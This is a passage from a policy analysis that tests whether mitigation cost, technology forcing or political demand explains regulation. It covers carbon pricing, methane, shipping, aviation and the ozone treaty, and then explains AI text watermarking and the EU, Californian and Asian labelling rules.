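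*Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a textbook chapter on interest groups, argues that politics itself determines how a policy's costs are spread, so the grid can't treat that spread as an independent cause. The chapter looks instead at which groups are organised. Its example of an unorganised group is the future victims of gun violence, who do not yet know who they are. The same is true of the future victims of a misaligned AI system, while the victims of a faked intimate image can testify to a legislature.

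Another difficulty, Gustavsson argues, is that costs and benefits depend on the starting point. If developers already publish their model weights, a ban is a loss for them and for everyone who uses the models. If weights are normally private, allowing publication benefits those same people and spreads the risk across the public. The same choice about open weights can therefore fit two different boxes.

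A safety rule may also benefit competitors of those it restricts. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) mentions an early twentieth-century law limiting the hours of women who operated lifts. Some of the women complained that its real purpose was to give their jobs to men. Restrictions on open-weight models raise a similar suspicion that their real purpose is to help competitors.

Some evidence suggests that personal exposure creates demand for AI rules. In a survey experiment, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that people who expected AI to affect them badly more strongly preferred safety-oriented regulation in all three areas it covered, including work and policing. People who saw AI as unpredictable also preferred safety more strongly, which could help explain demand for rules on misalignment even without a visible victim. But legislatures often ignore public preferences when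 an organised group wants something else.

A review in Prospect questions Culpepper and Lee's argument that corporate scandals create demand for regulation, because scandals may no longer unite the public as they once did. In a survey after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, 31% of Democrats blamed a lack of regulation, compared with 14% of Republicans. The gap was wider between Democrats who had first heard the news from left-leaning media (42%) and Republicans who relied on right-wing sources (12%).

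### How problems meet solutions

John Kingdon, another American political scientist, tried to explain why a proposal can go nowhere for years and then pass quickly. His 1984 book described three largely separate "streams", which Cairney and Jones (2016) summarise in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach*.

- Problems: attention jumps from one issue to another, often after a disaster or other "focusing event".
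- Policies: specialists develop and revise solutions, a process that usually takes much longer than a burst of public attention.
- Politics: elections, interest groups and the national mood change what lawmakers are willing to do.

A major change needs all three to come together during a brief "policy window". Kingdon's "policy entrepreneurs" prepare a solution in advance and wait for a problem to attach it to. They may care more about the solution than the problem. *Garbage Can As a Model of Policy Making* reproduces a passage in which Kingdon observed that people often promote solutions out of self-interest, such as to keep a job or expand a department. After a deepfake scandal, for example, a company selling watermarks may have a proposal ready for a legislator in a hurry.

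Kingdon's account overlaps with the cost hypothesis. He argues that ideas survive among specialists partly because they are technically feasible and their expected cost is tolerable, and that attention can move to a problem because people sense that a good solution already exists. A cheap, mature mitigation is therefore more likely to be ready when a policy window opens. Unlike the cost hypothesis, Kingdon's account implies that the mitigation will go unused until then.

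Large policy changes can happen without a well-developed solution. Cairney and Jones contrast Kingdon with Baumgartner and Jones, who found that a sudden rush of attention can produce radical change where institutions have little commitment to existing policy. The European response to ChatGPT's release in 2022 may be an example. The European Union was already negotiating its AI Act, and legislators went on to draft a new chapter on general-purpose models, although methods for making such models safe were far from mature.

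The main problem with Kingdon's account is that it can fit almost any law after the fact. Cairney and Jones note an earlier finding that most studies inspired by it use it superficially. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis report complaints that researchers define its central terms inconsistently, and describe an effort to agree on testable hypotheses. To apply the account usefully to AI, researchers have to define beforehand what counts as a visible victim or a focusing event. Otherwise, they can explain the presence or absence of any rule by saying that a policy window did or didn't open.

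### Competition as a confounding factor

Steel and several other hard-to-abate industries also sell in international markets. If governments regulate them lightly, the reason could be the cost of cutting emissions or the fear of losing customers to foreign producers. A similar ambiguity applies to misalignment and open-weight models, because expensive safety work could slow a company relative to its rivals, and national rules could slow American developers relative to Chinese ones. Cost and competition both predict neglect, so neglect alone doesn't show which one caused it.

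Part of the confusion comes from the definition of mitigation cost, which includes lost revenue. Suppose a safety measure costs a developer $10 million a year if every competitor adopts it. If the developer adopts it alone, it also loses $90 million in sales, so its mitigation cost is $100 million acting alone and $10 million under a common rule. The extra $90 million is the cost of going first, and an international agreement could remove most of it without any technical progress.

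The car standards avoided much of this problem. They applied to all cars sold in the United States, wherever the manufacturer was based, so American companies did not lose domestic customers to dirtier imports. The first company to request a suspension was Volvo, which is Swedish. This broad coverage may be one reason the law survived strong opposition. A rule on AI models offered to customers in a country can work the same way, but a rule on models developed in that country would not cover those developed abroad.

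Competition may also weaken a company's response to a rule. Lee's group found that US companies took out fewer safety patents when foreign manufacturers had a larger share of the market. The group did not find the same pattern for emission patents and could not explain the difference.

In the United States, fear of falling behind affects the whole debate on AI regulation. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) notes that the federal AI Action Plan of 2025 warned against "smothering" AI in bureaucracy. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) studied reports from AI committees in 18 US states and found that the reports stressed benefits more than risks. Yet the number of state AI laws rose from one in 2016 to more than 131 by 2024, while national policy largely stalled. Concern about competitiveness evidently did not prevent regulation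 altogether, but it may have affected which risks the laws addressed and how strict they were.

The most informative cases are those where cost and competition predict different outcomes. Retrofitting buildings is expensive, but a landlord can't lose tenants to a building abroad, so strict rules on buildings and weak rules on steel would suggest that competition is the reason. Customer verification is fairly cheap but exposed to foreign competition, so if governments are slow to regulate it, competition is again the likelier explanation.

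### What each view predicts

Technology forcing is more a theory of what happens after a rule is adopted than of which rule comes first. It mainly predicts that mitigation costs will fall faster after a government sets a credible, measurable requirement than they would without one. The table's technology-forcing column therefore lists the conditions for success, while the other two columns give the expected timing and strictness of rules.

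| AI risk | Cost hypothesis | Technology forcing | Political demand | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled synthetic content | Early rules, fairly binding on cooperative companies | A deadline for marks that survive editing would produce better marks | Rules follow scandals and are strictest where victims are identifiable | Cost favours general labelling; political demand favours rules on particular abuses |
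| Unverified customers | Fairly early rules, first where sellers already know their customers | Mandatory checks would soon become cheaper and more accurate | Little action before a publicised attack or near miss | Cost predicts rules without an incident; political demand predicts a wait |
| Misalignment | Procedural duties until a convincing safety test exists | Strict rules fail without a measurable target, so rules should force better tests first | Weak rules until a frightening event, then possibly very strict ones | After a shock, only political demand predicts strict rules before a mature mitigation |
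| Misuse of open-weight models | Weak rules or none, unless closed developers lobby for them | A requirement for durable safeguards works only if research is promising and foreign developers face it too | Rules depend on a visible attack and on which developers organise better | Cost predicts continued neglect; political demand allows a sudden ban |

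## What climate policy shows about cheap and costly sectors

Across the 79 countries in the OECD's *Effective Carbon Rates 2025*, 77% of the carbon dioxide from electricity generation carried a positive carbon rate in 2023, compared with 29% of that from industry's energy use. Methane and nitrous oxide from farming, roughly a tenth of all emissions in the data, carried no carbon price. Electricity has cheap clean substitutes, while heavy industry and livestock mostly don't, so at first sight these figures support the cost hypothesis.

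The effective carbon rate on a tonne of emissions is the sum of carbon taxes, fuel excise taxes, and the price of a permit in an emissions trading system. A tonne subject to a €10 carbon tax and €20 in fuel excise tax has a rate of €30. The table gives the share of each sector's energy emissions with a rate above zero, and the share with a rate above €30.

| Sector | Any positive rate | Above €30 a tonne |
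|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 77% | just over 4% |
| Off-road transport, such as aviation | 56% | over 20% |
| Buildings | over a third | about 18% |
| Industry | 29% | 9% |

Governments have put a carbon price on most emissions from electricity, a larger share than in any other sector in the table. But that price is usually low, and electricity has the lowest price of the sectors listed.

China accounts for much of this. Its power stations emit about 48% of the electricity emissions in the sample, and its national trading system covered all of them at a permit price of about €8. Without China, the share of electricity emissions with a price would fall from 77% to about 56%. China's trading systems covered only about a tenth of its industrial emissions in 2023, so excluding China would probably also raise industry's share and narrow the gap further.

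China also distorts the comparison of permit prices. Industrial emissions inside a trading system face an average price of about €37, against €14 for electricity, before counting any permits that companies receive free. The global average for electricity is low because so much of the electricity in trading systems is Chinese, so the gap doesn't show that governments are harsher on steel than on power. In the EU, both sectors use the same permits, which cost about €84 in 2023.

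Road transport is a bigger problem for the cost hypothesis. About 94% of its emissions carry a price, mainly through fuel taxes that average €97 a tonne where they apply. OECD analysts link the high rates on petrol and diesel to governments' long-standing use of these taxes to raise revenue. Many of the taxes long predate affordable electric cars, so the availability of a cheap substitute can't explain them. If anything, fuel was a good source of revenue because drivers had few alternatives and kept buying it.

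Data from 2023 alone also can't show which sector governments regulated first. The EU's emissions trading system covered both power stations and heavy industry from its launch in 2005, when solar power was still expensive. China started with power in 2021 and added steel, cement and aluminium in 2025, which is closer to the order the cost hypothesis predicts. But for the first year, China gave the newly covered companies free permits equal to their actual emissions, so the rule required little of them beyond measuring and reporting.

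Carbon rates only partly measure how strictly governments treat a sector, because they leave out rules that don't set a price, such as coal bans, fuel mandates and leak inspections.

### Free permits and foreign competition

Free permits reduce a company's bill without removing its reason to cut emissions. Suppose a steelworks emits 100,000 tonnes a year, receives free permits for 78% of that, and can buy the rest at €84 each. It pays about €1.8 million instead of €8.4 million. Cutting one more tonne still saves it €84, because it needs one fewer permit. But OECD analysts treat the average price as the better guide to long-term investment, and free permits greatly lower that average.

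| Sector, 2023 | Permit price | Share given free | Average price after free permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU electricity | €83.60 | 2% | €81.65 |
| EU industry | €83.60 | 78% | €18.65 |
| Canadian electricity | €44.28 | 80% | €8.67 |
| Canadian industry | €43.29 | 90% | €4.43 |
| Chinese electricity | €8.34 | 100% | €0 |
| Chinese industry | €7.02 | 98% | €0.14 |

In the EU, industry and the power sector face the same price for an extra tonne of emissions, but industry's average bill per tonne is less than a quarter of the power sector's. Trade exposure is a good explanation. European power stations compete mostly with each other. Before 2013, when the EU stopped giving most of them free permits, they often raised electricity prices as if they had paid for the permits. A steelmaker that did the same could lose its customers to imports.

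The EU's border charge is a sharper test of why companies were given free emissions permits. For goods that arrive from January 2026, importers of steel, cement, aluminium and a few other products have to pay for the emissions from making them. Under the law as adopted in 2023, European producers of those goods lose their free permits in stages by 2034. Withdrawing the permits because imports are charged makes sense if the permits were meant to protect companies from foreign competitors, but not if they were meant to compensate for the high cost of cutting emissions.

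Cutting emissions from buildings is costly, but the sector has no foreign competitors. A larger share of emissions is priced in buildings than in industry, and about twice the share is priced above €30. This suggests that competition explains carbon pricing better than cost does, but the evidence is weak because many governments also give households a discount on fuel taxes.

China gives its power stations all their permits free even though they have almost no foreign rivals, so competition doesn't explain the policy. The OECD lists the maturity of a trading system among the reasons for free permits, and China's was only two years old in 2023. Trade exposure probably explains most of the gap between power and industry within the EU, but much less of the gap between Europe and China.

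Industry's costs may be lower than companies say. Climate Analytics accepts that steel and cement face real technical difficulties, but blames slow progress mainly on policy, investment and institutional inertia. It argues that the label "hard to abate" has encouraged companies to rely too much on carbon capture and on offsets, which are payments for emission cuts elsewhere. If that is right, some of the correlation between cost and weak regulation exists because weak regulation keeps costs high. A company that persuades a government its costs are high gets more free permits, invests less in cleaner production, and so really does have high costs ten years later.

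### Coal power and methane leaks

Sector averages hide the cases where cost and regulation don't match. The table below has an example of each combination. Because the examples were easy to find, they show that each combination exists but not how common it is.

| | Regulated | Resisted or neglected |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to reduce | Coal power: new wind and solar usually cost less than new fossil plants | Oil and gas methane: companies could avoid over a third of it at no net cost |
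| Costly to reduce | Aviation fuel: biofuel costs nearly three times as much as ordinary jet fuel | Shipping and livestock: clean fuels cost several times as much as oil, and most cuts in cattle methane cost over $100 a tonne |

New solar power cost $44 a megawatt-hour in 2025 and onshore wind $33, according to figures from the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) reported by Balkan Green Energy News (2026). More than 90% of the large renewable projects that started operating that year produced power more cheaply than the cheapest new fossil plant in their market. IRENA's *91% of New Renewable Projects Now Cheaper Than Fossil Fuels Alternatives* (2025) reported that solar was 41% cheaper than the lowest-cost fossil option in 2024 and onshore wind 53% cheaper, but warned of problems with financing and grid connections. These figures compare only new plants. Closing an existing coal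 station early can cost more than this comparison implies, because its owner has already paid to build it.

Germany plans to end coal power by 2038 (Das, 2026, *Germany aims to phase out fossil fuels by 2045*), and South Korea's climate ministry has presented a plan to do so by 2040 (Enerdata, 2026, *South Korea details plans to phase out coal-fired power by 2040*). Germany's grid regulator will force no closures in 2026, because voluntary closures have already taken coal capacity below the level the law allows for 2029 (Collins and Wettengel, 2026, *German regulator says no new coal operation bans needed*). Cheap renewables partly explain the voluntary closures, but so do the EU's carbon price and the public money that Germany offered for early closure.

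Even so, Germany's coal exit isn't secure. The government has delayed a report on phasing out lignite, the dirtiest form of coal, and The Express Tribune's *Germany may continue to run some coal plants* (2026) describes growing expectations that some plants will run for longer. Elsewhere, companies are still planning 606 new coal power projects, according to Urgewald's *The Global Coal Exit List 2026* (2026), and Chinese companies account for 70% of the planned plants. Coal is a good example of a regulated sector with low mitigation costs in Germany, but a poor one in much of Asia.

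Methane from oil and gas is harder to explain with the cost hypothesis. Methane is the main component of natural gas, so a company that stops a leak has more gas to sell. The International Energy Agency's *No sign that global energy-related methane emissions fell in 2025* puts methane emissions from oil and gas at 81 million tonnes a year. Companies could avoid nearly 30 million tonnes of that at the production stage at no net cost, using established measures that appear as blocks below zero on an abatement cost curve, such as finding and repairing leaks or replacing pumps that release gas by design.

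In the Global Methane Pledge, 159 countries and the EU promised to cut methane emissions by 30% by 2030, but the IEA finds no sign that fossil-fuel methane is falling. Companies now leak about 10% less methane per unit of oil and gas at the production stage than in 2019, but rising output has offset this reduction.

The largest markets are now weakening or delaying their rules. *How the Oil Industry Is Pushing EPA to 'Effectively Gut' Methane Rules* (Santarsiero, 2026), published by the campaigning outlet DeSmog, reports that the US Congress repealed the rule that implemented a fee on excess methane. In October 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed loosening its 2024 standards for oil and gas (EPA, 2026). The proposal would end a programme in which certified third parties report very large leaks, and would let more oil producers burn off gas instead of piping it to customers.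 The agency says the changes would save $45 billion, though it puts the cost of the 2024 rules at $18 billion. The two figures may cover different years or count different things, but both suggest that the mitigation does not pay for itself.

Compliance cost and mitigation cost differ here for practical reasons. A company can recover the cost of repairing a large leak by selling the gas it saves, but it can't recover the cost of inspecting thousands of small wells that don't leak. An oil well far from a pipeline may have no buyer for its gas. The IEA's figures use average energy prices, so they don't describe every well. Still, if repairs were as profitable as the figures suggest, companies should be making more of them without a law. Either the estimates leave out some costs, or companies have better uses for their money and attention.

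The EU already requires its own oil and gas producers to find and repair methane leaks. It had also planned to make importers show, from January 2027, that their foreign suppliers monitor methane to an equivalent standard. The Brussels Times' *EU delays methane rules for fossil fuel imports, citing energy-market pressures* (2026) reports a deal to delay this requirement until January 2029. The European Parliament approved the delay by 341 votes to 224, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back 2-year delay of methane monitoring for EU's energy importers* (2026), and as of late November the member states still had to endorse it. Importers had warned that they might not find enough compliant fuel while conflict in the Middle East was straining supplies.

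That conflict also raised fuel prices, which made captured gas more valuable and therefore mitigation cheaper. The cost hypothesis predicts that rules would then become stricter, but the EU postponed them. Political demand is a better explanation, because voters notice their heating bills and few are aware of methane emissions.

Norway banned routine flaring, the burning of unwanted gas at wells, in 1971, and taxed venting and flaring from 2015. It now has the lowest methane emissions per unit of oil and gas of any country. The IEA calculates that global oil and gas methane emissions would fall by more than 90% if every country matched Norway's rate, so the obstacle elsewhere is evidently not a lack of technology.

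### Ships, cattle and aircraft

Shipping produces nearly 3% of the world's greenhouse gases and runs almost entirely on oil. Ammonia or methanol made with renewable electricity could replace it, but estimates commonly put these fuels at two to four times the price of ordinary marine fuel. The head of Wärtsilä, a Finnish company that sells cleaner ship technology, says the necessary technology already exists. It is not yet widely used. Biofuels, the most available alternative, supplied 1.2% of reported marine fuel in 2025 (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*).

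In April 2025 the members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN body that regulates shipping, approved a draft called the Net-Zero Framework. It set two limits on emissions per unit of fuel energy, one stricter than the other. A ship would pay $100 for each tonne it emitted between the two limits and $380 for each tonne above the looser one.

Governments have twice put off adopting the charge. The United States threatened sanctions and visa restrictions against countries that backed it, and in October 2025 the IMO voted to delay the decision by a year. It postponed the decision again on 4 December 2026, as ABC News' *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026) reports. Negotiators will work from a new outline, under which ships would have to comply from January 2030 at the earliest.

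The outline is weaker as well as later. According to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), the outline replaces the two limits with a single one, which would split in two at an unspecified date. It would also let companies that miss their targets invest in clean shipping projects, possibly earning a return, instead of paying into a common fund. Even this version may not pass.

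High costs do not seem to explain the delay, given who opposed the framework. The leading opponents were the United States, Saudi Arabia and other oil producers. World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) says that most countries backed the core design and a handful blocked it. The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, said it was disappointed that governments had not reached a final agreement. It wants one global rule in place of separate regional charges, such as the one the EU has imposed on shipping since 2024.

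The main losers from a rule are therefore not always the companies that have to obey it. A global charge would treat competing shipowners alike, and they could pass much of the cost on to customers, but an oil exporter could not pass on the loss of a market. A comparison of fuel prices would not include that loss.

Livestock is a clearer example of a costly sector that policy has neglected. Cattle produce methane as they digest their food, and the IPCC estimated in 2022 that only about a quarter of the technically possible cuts in this methane would cost $100 a tonne or less. In 2024, New Zealand abandoned its plan to price farm emissions, while Denmark agreed to tax livestock emissions from 2030 at 300 kroner (about €40) a tonne. A tax deduction reduces Denmark's effective rate to about €16, less than a fifth of what EU power stations paid for permits in 2023.

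All three main explanations predict weak rules on livestock. Mitigation is expensive, farmers compete with foreign producers and organise well, and regulators can't measure every cow's emissions. The livestock case therefore provides little evidence for choosing between the explanations.

Some governments require clean aviation fuel even though it is expensive. The EU's aviation safety agency put the average 2024 price of aviation biofuel at about €2,085 a tonne, against €734 for ordinary jet fuel. If each tonne of biofuel avoids three tonnes of carbon dioxide, the abatement cost is about €450 a tonne, more than five times the EU's 2023 permit price. Synthetic fuel made from captured carbon and hydrogen costs far more. A 2023 EU law requires fuel suppliers at EU airports to include 2% sustainable fuel from 2025, 6% from 2030 and 70% from 2050. Britain's similar mandate also started at 2%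 in 2025 and rises to 10% in 2030.

The small first step helps explain how this passed. Replacing 2% of jet fuel with biofuel at those prices adds less than 4% to an airline's fuel bill, and a smaller percentage to ticket prices. At 70%, the same price difference would more than double the fuel bill. A high cost per tonne is easier to impose when few tonnes are required at first and most of the expense is decades away. By 2025, major European airlines were already asking to delay the 2030 target.

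The EU also addressed competition between airlines. The mandate applies to fuel for flights leaving EU airports, whichever country the airline comes from. Airlines must load most of the fuel for those flights at the departure airport, so they can't easily avoid the mandate by refuelling abroad. Suppliers that fall short face fines of at least twice the price difference between the mandated fuel and conventional fuel. Technology forcing has a chance of working under these conditions, but it is too early to tell whether the mandate will make the fuel cheap.

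Shipping and aviation have similar technical problems and high costs, so other causes must explain why they are treated differently. One is that the EU could pass its aviation law without the consent of Saudi Arabia or the United States. For a risk that crosses borders, the cost of mitigation may matter less than whether the countries that would lose from a rule can block it.

### Which came first in the ozone treaty

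The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a test of whether low mitigation costs lead to regulation or result from it. The treaty restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foams. CFCs damage the ozone layer, which blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. The first version required a 50% cut by 1998, and amendments in 1990 and 1992 made this a complete ban. Within a decade, production and consumption had fallen by more than 80%.

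Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer*, an essay by the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., argues that substitutes made the treaty possible. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, identified a leading alternative in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. It applied for more than 20 patents on alternatives around the time of the treaty, and by 1988 a DuPont executive described the alternatives as a large market opportunity. Pielke also doubts that public pressure forced the decision. In an American poll a few months after the signing, ozone depletion ranked 14th of 28 environmental problems.

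In a reply published by the environmental magazine Grist, the legal scholar Ted Parson, who wrote a history of ozone policy, calls it a common error to say that substitutes for CFCs were ready. In 1979 DuPont reported that alternatives were possible in principle but would cost at least twice as much as CFCs and need ten years of research. When the threat of regulation receded, DuPont and its competitors stopped that research within about a year. In 1986 the industry accepted something like a freeze on emissions, then protested loudly when negotiators moved towards a 50% cut. Parson dates the important technical advances to early 1988 and later.

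DuPont gave nearly the same account of the technology in 1979 and in 1986. According to Parson, most people took it in 1979 to mean that substitutes were hardly feasible, but in 1986, with encouragement from environmental groups and EPA officials, they took it to mean that several years of work would probably produce some. Policymakers interpreted the estimated mitigation cost differently even though it had barely changed, which is a reason not to treat cost as a fixed fact that comes before the politics.

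The economist Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, tested the two accounts with data. Dugoua listed 14 molecules that experts had considered the best candidates to replace CFCs, then counted how many US patents and scientific articles mentioned each one every year. A rise after 1987 could simply reflect more chemical research in general. The comparison group therefore consisted of 28 industrial air pollutants with similar trends before the treaty and no connection to ozone. The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts one change from the other:

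effect = (substitutes after − substitutes before) − (comparison after − comparison before).

Between 1988 and 1992, the treaty was associated with about 21 extra patents a year for each substitute, an increase of almost 400% over the earlier average of 5.4. Scientific articles rose by more than 500%. A second method, synthetic control, compares the substitutes with a weighted mix of pollutants chosen to match their earlier history. It gave smaller increases, about 135% for patents and 180% for articles. The effect is large with either method, but the gap between 135% and 400% is a reason not to rely on the higher figure.

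Dugoua also considered whether companies had finished the work earlier and kept it secret. If so, patent filings should have jumped as soon as the treaty made the inventions valuable, but they rose gradually. Chemists had known of the molecules for decades, but companies still had to learn how toxic they were, how to make them cheaply in bulk, and how to adapt existing equipment to them.

The study measures research activity, so it can't show directly how far the treaty lowered the price of substitutes. It also can't fully separate the effect of the treaty from that of the news that followed. In March 1988 scientists attributed the ozone hole over Antarctica to CFCs, and DuPont announced that it would stop making them. Dugoua found a similar rise in patents for molecules with no use in consumer products, so consumer pressure is unlikely to explain the increase. But companies may also have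 been responding to the prospect of a total ban, which the scientific news made more likely. The estimates are best read as the combined effect of the treaty and the stricter rules that companies expected to follow.

Pielke's account is stronger for the early cuts. *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* (Dugoua 2021), an earlier version of the study, notes that the United States, Canada and several other countries banned CFCs in spray cans in the late 1970s, when a pump-action spray was a cheap replacement. In 1980 the EPA proposed to freeze other uses, for which manufacturers expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much, and industry blocked the proposal. The cost hypothesis predicts this order. Even in 1987, companies could make substantial cuts cheaply by recycling CFCs and using them more efficiently. The later cuts, especially in refrigeration and air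 conditioning, needed new chemicals.

So the treaty began with a target that was partly cheap to meet, and companies then did the research that made a complete ban affordable. This resembles policy sequencing, except that Dugoua found no subsidies for research on substitutes. The first restriction prompted that research instead, because companies found it credible. The treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out and threatened to ban products made with CFCs, so a producer could not expect to escape by moving abroad.

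Luck may also have played a part, through two events unrelated to the cost of substitutes. Dugoua repeats an account by the chief American negotiator in which President Reagan unexpectedly overruled officials who opposed the treaty, perhaps because he had twice had skin cancer removed. And Britain, a leading opponent of the controls in Europe, had just given up the presidency of the European Community.

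The bans on CFCs in spray cans, where replacing them was cheap, did not stimulate research on the harder uses and did little to lower the cost of replacing CFCs there. There were few patents and articles on the 14 substitutes until 1987, almost a decade after the American ban. Companies started serious work only when a rule covered the uses for which they had no ready replacement. If AI companies respond in the same way, an early law on labelling synthetic images would give them little reason to work on misalignment.

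## Labelling AI-generated content

Of the four AI risks, unlabelled synthetic content should fit the cost hypothesis best, because developers can mark their systems' output at little expense and several governments now require it. If those rules came late, or before the marking tools existed, that would therefore cast serious doubt on the hypothesis.

### How marking works

The simplest mark is a visible label, such as a logo on an image or a notice beside a post. It needs no special technology, but ordinary users may not understand what it means, as Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) point out in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*.

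A file's metadata can name the program that made the file. Since anyone can edit ordinary metadata, an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for signing it. The program adds a cryptographic signature, which no longer matches if someone alters the metadata. Signed metadata can still be removed, though, and social media platforms often strip metadata automatically to save bandwidth and protect privacy.

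A watermark is part of the content, so stripping the metadata doesn't remove it. A text watermark uses the model's choice of words, since text has no pixels to adjust. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and usually has several acceptable candidates for each.

In 2023 John Kirchenbauer and co-authors proposed a scheme that uses this choice. Before each word, the scheme uses a secret key and the preceding text to divide the vocabulary at random into a favoured list and the rest. The model raises the scores of the favoured words slightly, so it picks them more often. Readers see normal text, but anyone with the key can reconstruct the lists and count the favoured words.

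Suppose a passage has 200 words and the favoured list always holds half the vocabulary. Someone writing without the key would use about 100 favoured words by chance, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½) = √50, or about 7. If the detector finds 130, then

z = (130 − 100) / √50 ≈ 4.2.

The count is 4.2 standard deviations above what chance predicts, and only about one unmarked passage in 75,000 would score that high. In a 20-word message, the same proportion would mean 13 favoured words where chance predicts 10, and about one unmarked message in eight would have at least that many. Detection is therefore much less reliable for short texts. Marking also requires the model to have more than one good option, so the answer to "2 + 2 =" can't be marked.

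SynthID-Text, a later method from Google DeepMind, can watermark text without changing the model's word probabilities. A model normally uses random numbers to choose between words of similar probability, and SynthID-Text derives those numbers from the key instead. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) compares this to playing a board game with the digits of pi in place of dice. The moves look just as random, but someone who knows the digits can check afterwards whether the moves match them.

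### What a mark costs

Anthropic and Google have both assessed watermarking in their own products. Anthropic, whose Claude models use a version of SynthID-Text, says the watermark needs no extra tokens, barely affects speed and doesn't change the price. Google compared users' ratings of watermarked and unwatermarked text across nearly 20 million Gemini responses and found no difference.

An outside test found broadly similar results. In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) applied the public version of SynthID-Text to two models that anyone can download. On 500 general questions, adding the watermark changed the quality of the answers no more than rerunning the model with a new random seed. On 364 programming problems, the safety tax was about three percentage points for one model, whose success rate fell from 63.8% to 60.7%, and there was no measurable drop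 for the other.

Marking also benefits AI developers themselves. Their models can get worse when trained on AI-generated material, and a mark makes that material easier to filter out.

The larger cost is commercial, because many customers want content that doesn't look machine-made. Rijsbosch and colleagues found nine image generators that added visible labels, and five of them let users turn the labels off, in some cases by paying for a subscription. When Anthropic announced its text watermark in August 2026, the business press reported that some users had cancelled their subscriptions. A tool that supposedly removed the watermark collected more than 10,000 stars on GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

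OpenAI had built a text watermark years earlier but withheld it. It explained in 2024 that people could get around the mark, that even a low error rate would wrongly flag a lot of text at that scale, and that the burden would fall unevenly on non-native speakers who rely on AI to write. Some of these harms would fall on the public, and no developer's budget includes them. Watermarks could also reduce privacy, because a company could give each customer a different key and trace text back to its source. Anthropic says that its watermark carries no identifying information, but Nemecek and colleagues note that no outside test can confirm this.

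Part of the commercial cost comes from labelling before competitors do, and a rule covering every provider largely removes that part. Anthropic says it watermarks because of the EU's law, so a low technical cost was apparently not enough to persuade it.

### What the rules require

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide generative AI to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form. Systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to the law firm CMS. Separately, anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake, a realistic fake of a real person, place or event, must tell viewers that it is artificial.

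The marking duty requires technical solutions to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". Orrick's *EU AI Act — Transparency Obligations for AI-Generated Content (Article 50)* (2026) notes that the same sentence also takes account of implementation costs and "the generally acknowledged state of the art". Breaking the rule can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

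In strictness, this is somewhere between disclosure and a performance standard. A provider has to achieve a result, but the article doesn't specify what share of marked content a detector must recognise. A voluntary code, which about 190 organisations had signed by August, is more specific and calls for both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Officials were still drafting common standards for marking and detection when the December deadline arrived, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网科技, *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%*, 2026).

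The duty to tell readers about AI-written text is much narrower. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, it generally covers published text that informs the public about certain matters of public interest. It does not apply if a person has properly reviewed the text and someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, points out the odd result that an email Claude has only proofread may carry a watermark, while a publisher can run an article written entirely by AI with no label.

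California's AI Transparency Act took effect the same weekend. It covers images, video and audio, but not text. Providers must embed a hidden record of who made the content, with which system and when, and must give the public a free tool for reading it. On 30 September the state amended the law with immediate effect. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes a mixture of tighter and looser rules. The law no longer applies only to systems with more than a million monthly users. The hidden record must now be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent technically feasible. But providers no longer have to offer users a visible label.

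Three Asian governments moved earlier, without waiting for the EU or the United States, so fear of losing business to foreign competitors evidently did not stop them. China has required visible labels and metadata marks since September 2025, and platforms must check for them. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies to identify generative AI output, with a grace period before fines begin. India amended its rules for online platforms in February 2026 to require labels on synthetic audio and visual content.

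### Whether tools or scandals came first

The word "deepfake" comes from a Reddit user who posted face-swapped pornography in 2017, which is a reasonable date to start the clock.

| Period | Techniques | Events | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2019 | Image watermarks and file metadata are already old | Face-swapped pornography spreads online | China requires labels on synthetic audio and video; California restricts unlabelled election deepfakes |
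| 2021–2022 | C2PA publishes its first standard; Scott Aaronson proposes a text watermark | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | The European Commission proposes that people disclose deepfakes |
| 2023–2024 | Kirchenbauer's scheme appears; Google adds a text watermark to Gemini | A fake Biden voice phones New Hampshire voters; fake sexual images of Taylor Swift circulate | The EU adds machine-readable marking and adopts its Act; California passes its law |
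| 2025–2026 | Other large developers adopt text watermarks | Users of the chatbot Grok undress photographs of real people | The Asian, EU and Californian marking duties take effect |

Visible labels fit the cost hypothesis well. They were cheap from the start, and China and California required them within about two years of the first deepfakes. The timing also fits the view that scandals lead to regulation, because nobody had asked for such labels until deepfakes appeared.

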